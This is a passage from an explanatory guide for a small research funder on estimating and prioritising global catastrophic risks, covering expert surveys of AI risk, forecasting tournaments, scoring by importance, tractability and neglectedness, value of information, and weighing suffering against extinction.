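The small research funder can get most of the benefit with much less work. It should first separate causes from outcomes, which takes little effort and removes the overlaps that come from mixing the two. It can then label each scenario with every cause that was probably necessary, ask experts about the few pairs most likely to matter, and give the total as a range. Ten causes make only 45 pairs, and Ord's arithmetic suggests that most pairs of rare, unrelated disasters can wait. Pathways are worth drawing where a grant could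 address a large overlap, such as a grant for research on AI tools that could help someone make a virus. A full network makes sense only if the funder suspects that a feedback loop would change its decision and can find people who know enough to estimate the links.

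## Estimating how likely and how severe each category is

Once the small research funder has settled its categories, it can ask how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be. It can't answer these questions separately because, as Baum (2020) points out in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. A figure of 2 per cent for war therefore means little until somebody states how much damage would qualify and by what date.

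### Where the numbers come from

Researchers base their estimates on models, human judgement or the frequency of past events, and they often combine these. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) reviewed 67 claims that put numbers on threats to humanity's existence, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods by their rigour, how well they handle uncertainty, whether researchers with few resources can use them, and how useful they are for communication and policy, and concluded that no single method is best.

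Past frequency works best for natural hazards that have struck many times. Humanity has never gone extinct, but its survival for 2,000 centuries sets a rough ceiling on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If that risk were *p* in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be (1 − *p*)<sup>2000</sup>. With *p* at 0.15 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so a much higher risk would make humanity's survival surprising. The ceiling may be somewhat too low, because people can make this estimate only if humanity has survived. The survival record can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered viruses or advanced AI, which did not exist for almost all of that time.

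Researchers can model a catastrophe by dividing the path to it into steps and estimating each one. For nuclear winter, climate scientists can model how far soot would lower temperatures, and crop scientists can model the effect on harvests. Other steps are much less certain. Suppose a nuclear war has a 30 per cent chance of killing half of humanity, and civilisation then has a 10 per cent chance of never recovering. If civilisation would always recover from smaller losses, the chance that a war leads to permanent collapse is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. A better climate model would improve the first estimate but not the second, which depends on how much damage a civilisation can take.

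Judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a specialist workshop, describes three possible sources of it: subject experts, skilled forecasters, and language models that simulate experts. Participants thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field and an understanding of AI development, and that few people have both. They found it promising that simulated experts' estimates had correlated strongly with those of real experts. Correlation is a weak test, though, because estimates that were all ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the true values.

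The funder's five candidates differ greatly in how much they depend on judgement.

| Category | Past frequency | Models | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Useful for natural outbreaks | How a disease with known properties would spread | Whether someone will make and release an engineered virus |
| Nuclear winter | No past cases | Soot, temperature and harvests | Whether a large nuclear war will start, and whether survivors could rebuild |
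| AI takeover | No past cases | Individual steps at most | Nearly everything |
| Permanent tyranny | How long past regimes lasted | Very little | Whether new technology could make a regime permanent |
| Suffering of artificial minds | No agreed cases | Very little | Whether such minds could suffer, how many there would be and how people would treat them |

Baum argues that better estimates would need large investments and that methods trade off rigour against accessibility. Beard and colleagues accept this in a published reply (abstract in the forum post *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*), but they think the field could easily improve on both. Baum also wants analyses to serve decisions. This is the more useful advice for a small funder, because an estimate isn't worth much of the funder's budget if it could not change which programme the funder supports.

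### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The largest attempt to score a whole set of categories covers only AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

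Respondents first answered in September 2025. They then saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own in October and again in November. 214 respondents completed all three rounds. The repeated rounds let people who had misread a definition correct their answers.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

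| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Up to $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
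| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, but accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

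Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
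| Competitive dynamics (a race to develop AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Below 10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could lie well outside them if the whole panel were too worried or too relaxed. The average severities are so close that the order of the five means almost nothing.

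Which risks make the top five also depends on the measure. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations lowered the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, which implies a chance of about 17 per cent under business as usual. That is higher than the figure for false information, but misaligned AI did not make the top five because its average severity was lower. Averaging gives the same score to a harm that is certain to be level 3 and one with an even chance of being level 1 or level 5. A funder concerned with catastrophes should therefore rank risks by their chance of reaching level 5.

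With pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. The risks that started highest tended to fall the most, perhaps because the experts thought they were easier to reduce, or because high figures have further to fall. The survey results are consistent with either explanation, and the survey included no question about which measures would work.

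### What counts as catastrophic

A loss of $100 billion in which nobody died would reach level 5, as would several kinds of harm that have no death toll or price, such as a global loss of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) therefore mistakenly summarised the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions. Nobody knows how much of the 21.5 per cent refers to deaths, because each expert may have had a different kind of level 5 harm in mind.

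The threshold is also low for this field. It is a tenth of the 10 million deaths and a hundredth of the $10 trillion that Baum used to define a global catastrophe in his 2009 review. Humanity could recover from most events of that size within a few years. We can therefore learn very little about existential risk from the figures, although the top level includes it.

A permanent global dictatorship and a $100 billion loss count as equally severe on this scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also has a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. The gap appeared when the original $10 billion threshold was raised because pilot testers thought it was too low, given that cybercrime may already cost more than that each year.

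The choice of experts may have raised the figures too. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, that worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey, and that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth, but it came only twentieth by severity among the people who rated it. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is a loose check because an estimate of 21.5 per cent would then agree with a forecast of about 2 per cent.

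### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is almost certain because 18 risks each have a chance of 10 per cent or more. Their reasons are that they did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The limits from the previous section put the chance of at least one catastrophe between 21.5 per cent, the largest single figure, and 100 per cent. If the categories were independent, with 18 of them at exactly 10 per cent and the other six at 5 per cent, the result would be:

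1 − 0.90<sup>18</sup> × 0.95<sup>6</sup> = 0.89

Since 10 and 5 per cent are minimum values, independence would imply at least 89 per cent. The published figures for the top five raise this to about 93 per cent.

The categories are unlikely to be independent, because several of them describe the same events. Saeri and colleagues explain that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. One expert cited deaths from AI-assisted drones in the war in Ukraine to justify a rating for dangerous capabilities, though most readers would probably file those deaths under weapons. Depending on how much the two categories overlap, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of them could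 be anywhere from 21.5 to 42.5 per cent.

Other categories overlap because they mix causes with outcomes. A race to develop AI is dangerous mainly because it leads to something else, such as an unsafe system or a cyberattack. Another expert rated lack of transparency low, reasoning that the harms it causes belong under other headings. An expert with the same expectations about the future who counted those harms under both headings would have rated it higher.

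The range would have been considerably narrower if participants had also estimated how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe of this size by 2030. Anyone who repeats the survey should ask every participant for this estimate, including those who rate only two or three categories.

### The missing score for artificial minds

Saeri and colleagues also asked about AI welfare, but left it out of their main figures. None of the ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems themselves. They told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it for AI, which many found difficult.

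The comments suggest respondents were answering different questions. One expert was almost certain there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might be many times worse than that of all factory farming so far. Another thought current systems were very probably incapable of suffering and worried about the harm people might do by wrongly believing otherwise. An average of these answers would have no clear meaning. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant. They add that the survey probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

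Even with a column for AI systems, the scale would be unsuitable for suffering risks. Level 5 has no upper limit, so a million victims and a trillion victims both score 5. A category with a one in a million chance of astronomical suffering, and otherwise no harm, would have an average severity of 1.000004 out of 5, lower than that of a category certain to cause only a few broken bones. A five-year horizon also excludes nearly all the futures Baumann describes.

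A mapmaker could instead ask separately whether a given kind of mind can suffer, how many such minds there might be, and how long and how intensely they would suffer. Experts on consciousness could answer the first question and engineers could help with the second. The answers would still be very uncertain, but a funder could see whether two people disagreed about minds or about the future of computing. Until someone has asked these questions, the map should mark the category as "not estimated", because a low number would suggest that somebody had judged the risk to be small.

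### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments help guard against vague questions. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline. Waiting for the deadline does not work for predictions of human extinction, but forecasters can check predictions of smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones.

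The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts tried to persuade one another over four stages. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1 per cent and of extinction at 0.38 per cent. The AI experts' figures were 12 and 3 per cent, about six and eight times as high. "Catastrophe" here meant roughly 800 million deaths, so the results cannot be compared directly with the Delphi study's.

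By 2025, the results of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and been too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend, but taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

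Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The superforecasters' worse record on AI is a reason to be cautious about their low estimates, but it doesn't establish that the experts' higher estimates are right, because predicting test scores and predicting whether humanity survives require different knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds estimates that assume neither scenario,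 along with forecasts made on 10 September by four leading AI models.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The expert figure for 2100 is less than half the 2022 figure, but different people answered, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. One model has matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test, which is good evidence about short-term questions but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe in 2050, for the same reason that the human tournament's results were. The models also have access to people's existing predictions,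 so a funder should not count their answers as an independent opinion.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance of a much smaller event by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This time the superforecasters were more pessimistic, at 70 per cent compared with the experts' 62 per cent. The experts' figure is 31 times their estimate for a catastrophe by the same year, which illustrates Baum's point about severity.

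Superforecasters may have given lower estimates of catastrophe in 2022 because they doubted that an accident would grow into one. The different order suggests that the reason was not a general belief that AI is safe. Forecasters in the 2026 survey disagreed about whether accidents would grow into catastrophes, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. Evidence about how governments respond to serious accidents could therefore change estimates more than another count of accidents.

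We can also use this smaller event to check the Delphi study. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying 62 per cent by a quarter gives roughly 16 per cent. This is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The Delphi scale also included harms to privacy, rights and democracy, which may explain part of the difference. The rest probably reflects who took part and how the researchers asked the questions and averaged the answers.

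Overlap also affects these forecasts. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming involved in nearly every path to catastrophe, while others regarded the dangers without AI as substantial. As with Ord's figure for war, subtracting the AI figure from the total would not give the risk from everything else.

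More specific questions can reduce this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if language models gained particular abilities. These estimates directly measure the connection between AI and pandemics, and the threshold and date make it possible to check the answer.

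### How far to trust the numbers

Some critics think nobody should base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its writers republished in autumn 2026, objects that these numbers look as if they come from a validated method but do not. The writers also argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's guess does not count as an explanation. They support quantitative forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's expert panel.

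Estimates of the same risk can differ too widely for a funder to treat any one of them as a measurement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second.

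A funder that refuses to write down probabilities still has to choose between programmes, and its choice will imply a view of which risks matter. It can use rough estimates for comparisons that would hold despite a large error. If Ord is right that natural pandemics have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this century, even the sceptics' figure for AI is twelve times as high, although that figure also covers existential catastrophes short of extinction. But even a small error could reverse the ranking of two AI risks rated at 18 and 21 per cent.

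The method of averaging can matter as much as the choice of experts. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published six members' estimates for AI as a potential precursor of existential risk: 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. Their combined figure was 9.7 per cent, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. The median of the six estimates is 13 per cent, and the ordinary average, which the Delphi study used, is 17 per cent. The funder should therefore record the range of answers and the method of averaging next to each estimate on its map, along with the threshold, the deadline and who was asked.

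## Turning a map into research priorities

To choose its research, a funder needs to know more than the size of each risk on its map. Thousands of people may already be working on the largest risk, and there may be no affordable study that would help reduce it. A small research funder should first state the decision it has to make. It can then score each category by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and estimate how much a study could improve later decisions. Before spending anything, it should check whether the ranking would change if the risks were categorised differently.

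### Stating the decision

A useful statement gives the sum, the period and the options, for example "Which of our five programmes should receive $2 million over the next three years?" It should also name the people who would use the results. Barrett (2017) points out in *Value of GCR Information* that no well-funded body has reducing global catastrophic risk as its main aim. Space agencies, charities, companies and individual researchers each control part of the problem and have other goals too. NASA is an obvious user for a study of dark comets, but the funder of a study on whether artificial minds can suffer would have to think harder about who might act on the answer.

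The funder should also write down which programme it would choose today, without any scoring, so that it can compare that choice with its final grant and see whether the scoring changed its decision.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual scoring method comes from effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving with the first version and defines the three scores so that they multiply together. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that they could expect to solve by doubling the work on it. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has. Together they give the benefit of one extra researcher:

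benefit = *S* × *T* / *R*

Here *S* is the size of the problem, *R* is the current number of researchers, and *T* is the fraction of the problem solved by doubling *R*. Doubling takes *R* extra people and achieves *S* × *T*, so each contributes *S* × *T* / *R* on average.

The table below uses invented figures. Size is in percentage points of the chance of a global catastrophe this century.

| Problem | Size | Solved by doubling the work | Researchers now | Points averted per extra researcher |
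|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3 | 2% | 300 | 0.0002 |
| AI takeover | 5 | 1% | 500 | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear winter | 2 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.00002 |

AI takeover is the largest risk, but an extra researcher would achieve twice as much working on pandemics. The suffering of artificial minds has no estimate, so the funder has to calculate how much solving it would need to be worth for an extra researcher to achieve as much there as on pandemics. If 20 people study it and doubling that number would solve 1 per cent of the problem, solving all of it would need to be worth as much as removing 0.4 percentage points of catastrophic risk. The funder can discuss whether that is plausible without knowing the true figure.

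80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying. For example, a problem scores 16 for importance if solving it would remove 10 percentage points of extinction risk, 4 for tractability if doubling the effort spent on it would reduce it by 1 per cent, and 8 for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full-time. The total is 28, which represents a reduction in extinction risk of 10 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.001 percentage points per extra person.

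These scores are very rough. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only if the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. It treats a three-point gap, a factor of about 32, as a close call. By this standard, the tenfold gap between pandemics and nuclear winter in the table is too small to rank one above the other with confidence, and a funder whose staff knew a lot about nuclear winter could reasonably choose it.

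Tractability is usually the hardest score to estimate, because it is a forecast. Where people have tried similar measures, a funder can look at what those measures cost and achieved. For original research, it has to rely on judgement, preferably that of several experts. A 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving 10 per cent of it.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later work achieves less. Neglect is a good sign only if others have overlooked the problem for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which plays a part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard.

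The funder can also easily miscount the researchers. A drug company working on vaccines may do more against pandemics than a charity set up to prevent them. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and lowers the tractability score if others have already tried the promising ideas. The funder can do the same, as long as it doesn't both include the drug company in the count and lower the tractability score for the company's work.

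### What a study could be worth

Research can also change which measure people choose later. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. Ranking research topics by this value can give a very different order from ranking them by the size of the risks.

Suppose a government will pay for one of two measures that would feed people after a nuclear war. Measure A is a grain reserve, which would certainly prevent 10 units of harm. Measure B is a new way of producing food without sunlight. It would prevent 30 units if producers could expand fast enough, which has a probability of 0.25, and otherwise only 2. On average, B would prevent:

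0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 2 = 9

A government that had to choose now should therefore choose A. But suppose researchers could find out for certain whether B would work. If it would, the government would choose B and prevent 30 units. If not, it would choose A and prevent 10. The expected result is now:

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

Perfect information raises the expected result from 10 to 15 units, so it is worth 5 units. The funder should study B first, even though A is the better measure on present knowledge. Studying A would be worth nothing because its effect is already known. This would hold even if A addressed the largest risk on the map and B a much smaller one.

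Research helps with this choice only if the results could change it. If A prevented 40 units, even the best possible news about B would leave A ahead, so there would be no point in studying B before choosing. The government also has to be willing to act on the results. If there were only a one in five chance of that, the expected gain would fall from 5 units to 1.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not B works. It would favour B 35 per cent of the time, and B would then prevent 18 units on average. The expected result would be 0.35 × 18 + 0.65 × 10 = 12.8, so the study would be worth 2.8 units, a little over half the value of perfect information.

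To compare such gains with the price of a study, the funder needs them in money. Economists often do this by putting a price on a life, but Barrett thinks that may be inappropriate for disasters on this scale. He asks instead how much a funder could spend on research before the whole package became less cost-effective than acting without it:

value of research = *C*<sub>before</sub> × (*D*<sub>after</sub> / *D*<sub>before</sub>) − *C*<sub>after</sub>

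*C* is the cost of the chosen measure and *D* is the expected reduction in risk, before and after the research. If A and B each cost $10 million, perfect information about B is worth $5 million (10 × 15/10 − 10). If the research cost that much, the government would spend $15 million in total to prevent 15 units of harm, the same rate as A alone. Since no study removes all uncertainty, $5 million is an upper limit on the value of researching B.

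Barrett suggests starting with a broad, shallow model that covers many risks and measures but gives only a plausible range for each figure. Estimating the value of information then shows where more detail would be worthwhile. This suits a small funder that lacks the resources to model every risk carefully.

### When the categories change the ranking

In Barrett's worked example, a single change to the map reverses the result of comparing two measures. One is a system for tracking and deflecting asteroids, which would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. The other is a stored year's supply of food for seven billion people, which would cost about 70 cents a day each, or roughly $1.8 trillion. Tracking helps only against visible asteroids, but stored food could also help people survive a dark comet impact or a nuclear war.

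| | Nuclear war on the map | Nuclear war left off |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: cut in annual risk per dollar | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| Food: cut in annual risk per dollar | 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| Chance that food is the better measure | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Food is two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking if the map includes nuclear war, but only a twentieth as cost-effective if it doesn't. Leaving out nuclear war also reduces the value of further research by four fifths, because there is then hardly any doubt about which measure is better. Barrett calls his models notional and uses them only to illustrate the method, so this table is not a basis for actual spending decisions. The example still supports Avin and colleagues' advice to analyse a measure across all the risks it affects.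 It also assumes that budgets are no obstacle, but a small funder could afford neither measure and would do better to look for cheaper ones.

How broadly a category is defined can matter as much as whether it is on the map. In the seven-path example, AI accounted for 11 points of risk, including 4 from paths that also involved a pandemic. Suppose 110 researchers work on AI risk, and only five of them work on its connection with pandemics. If doubling the work would solve the same fraction of each problem, the funder can compare the points of risk per researcher, which are 0.1 for AI risk as a whole and 0.8 for its connection with pandemics.

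| Category | Points of risk | Researchers | Points per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI risk | 11 | 110 | 0.1 |
| AI risk that involves pandemics | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| The rest of AI risk | 7 | 105 | 0.07 |

Another candidate with 0.3 points per researcher would beat AI as a single category but lose to the part of AI that involves pandemics, even though the risks and the researchers are the same in both cases. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore get it by redrawing the categories.

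If the figures behind the narrow category's high score are right, a grant for that work would achieve more than an average grant for AI safety. But the funder should check the number of researchers, since people in other fields may be doing the same work under another name. If 35 biosecurity researchers already study viruses designed with AI, the total is 40, and the score drops to 4/40 = 0.1, the same as for AI as a whole.

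The advantage also shrinks as more researchers join. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the work achieves about as much as the last. On that assumption, the narrow category would lose its lead over the rest of AI risk once it had 60 researchers, since 4/60 equals 7/105. A large funder might support enough researchers to remove that lead, but a small one would not.

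The formula fails for a category with no researchers, because it divides by zero. A mapmaker could produce such categories endlessly by splitting risks into very small pieces. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year goes towards any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. On its scale, that is equivalent to about ten staff, which would lower the narrow category's score from 0.8 to 0.4.

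The funder can test its ranking by splitting the broadest categories, merging some of the narrowest and rescoring them all. A split is worth making only if a grant could fund work on one part without the other. The funder can be fairly confident in a candidate that ranks first under every reasonable division. If a candidate ranks first under only one, the funder should treat the result as a tie and consider what the funder itself could do unusually well, such as recruiting from a field it already knows.

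### Weighing suffering against extinction

Categorising risks cannot settle how bad one outcome is compared with another. Suppose extinction has a 5 per cent chance, astronomical suffering has a 0.1 per cent chance, and work on the two is equally tractable and neglected. Extinction is 50 times as likely, so suffering takes priority only if the funder considers it more than 50 times as bad.

That threshold depends on all the other estimates. If 1,000 researchers worked on extinction and 50 on astronomical suffering, suffering would need only 2.5 times the weight of extinction, because each extra person would add much more to the smaller field. If doubling the work on suffering also solved only a tenth as much of the problem, the threshold would rise to 25. A tenfold error in the 0.1 per cent figure would change the threshold by another factor of ten.

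If a funder chooses the weight by averaging over moral views, the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that astronomical suffering is 1,000 times as bad as extinction, and a 90 per cent chance that the two are equally bad. Measured in units of extinction, the average weight on suffering is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9, so suffering comes first. With the same beliefs, the funder could instead measure everything in units of suffering. Extinction would then be worth 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9 units, which makes suffering only 1.1 times as bad, so extinction comes first. It is better to put the threshold on the map and let readers decide whether their own weight is above or below it.

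### Measures that make another risk worse

*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) approaches the same conflict without numerical weights. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that it makes little sense to reduce one risk without considering whether this would increase others. He draws on the ethics of risk, which concerns when people may expose others to danger.

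On this approach, imposing a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed have not agreed to it, and if somebody else would benefit. It is harder still if the benefit is "pure", meaning it does not reduce anything bad. Knutsson gives the example of a driver who puts pedestrians in slightly more danger. This seems right if the driver is rushing an injured person to hospital to prevent chronic pain, but not if the aim is only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

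Knutsson thinks efforts to fill the future with happy lives are too much like the second driver. A project to settle space might lead to a wonderful future or a terrible one, but different individuals would probably exist in each. The victims in the terrible future would therefore bear the risk for other people's benefit, and none of them could have agreed to it. He doesn't consider the absence of future happy lives a disaster, just as he wouldn't consider a lifeless planet one.

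Extinction would also kill people who are alive now, and preventing those deaths is not a pure benefit. Knutsson counts each death as a personal disaster, so ten billion deaths are much worse than ten million, but he gives no extra weight to the end of the species. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

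This test is useful to a funder because it can be applied without agreeing on a weight. Preventing war between great powers would probably pass. Other options that might pass are some safety mechanisms for AI systems, moral education, and aid to victims of a war of aggression that also helps them defend themselves. Spreading humanity across many planets to protect it would need much closer study.

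As a strict rule, however, the test would exclude too much. Suppose a measure lowered the chance of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent but raised the chance of astronomical suffering from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. The measure would fail Knutsson's test, but it would be worth taking for anyone who weighted suffering less than 100 times as heavily as extinction. Even asteroid deflection might fail because, as Knutsson notes, the survival of a species makes the suffering of its future members possible. He avoids some of this problem by writing "generally", but he doesn't explain how large an increase would be acceptable.

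A map can include his point without the strict rule by recording which risks each measure would probably lower and which it might raise, as it does for risk factors. Where we don't know whether a measure would raise or lower a risk, and a lot depends on the answer, that question may be one of the most valuable to study.

### The problem rankings of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has used these scores to advise people on their careers. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation scored ten areas in 2016. It ranked AI risk first and health in developing countries last, and scored AI risk as more than a thousand times as promising. Readers could take a quiz to see how the order changed under different assumptions.

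Category width alone probably doesn't explain a thousandfold gap, which is much larger than the differences in the AI and pandemics example. But the areas on the list were very different from one another. One of them, promoting effective altruism, is a way of getting more people to work on problems, and its benefits overlap with those of the other areas. 80,000 Hours now warns that real differences are probably smaller than the differences in scores, because a very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant can turn out to be useful.

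*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation also redefined solvability, previously a qualitative score, as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This was an improvement because even when people disagree about the percentage, they know what it measures.

80,000 Hours ranks suffering risks below its top priorities and labels them "sometimes recommended". It knows of fewer good opportunities in this area and guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. It admits that the likelihood is hard to know because so few people have studied it. That uncertainty is a fairly strong reason to fund some research on suffering risks, though a weak reason to spend most of a budget on them. 80,000 Hours also says that research on how to reduce these risks might be particularly important.

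Besides its scores, the organisation considers other evidence about each problem and whether a person would be good at the work. It also says a large group should usually spread its members over several problems, because they can't all usefully work on the same one.

### How the US government chose six hazards

RAND's assessment for the US government shows how a list of risks can be settled before scoring begins. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Congress defined the threats it was concerned about and gave examples. Of the six examples in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), five are also on RAND's list, and the sixth is threats from emerging technologies.

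The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency then asked a research centre run by RAND to concentrate on six hazards. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes this request, which narrowed the sixth example to AI. Synthetic biology comes under pandemics, but other technologies, such as nanotechnology, had no category of their own. The six hazards therefore came from a legal definition and a client's request, not from a comparison of many candidates.

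The Act also required the government's report to Congress to include a "comprehensive list" of threats, even very unlikely ones, which six headings alone could hardly provide, and expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. The first report was due by December 2023 and later ones every ten years, which is a long gap in a field that includes AI. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the first assessment came out about two weeks before 13 November 2024, more than ten months late.

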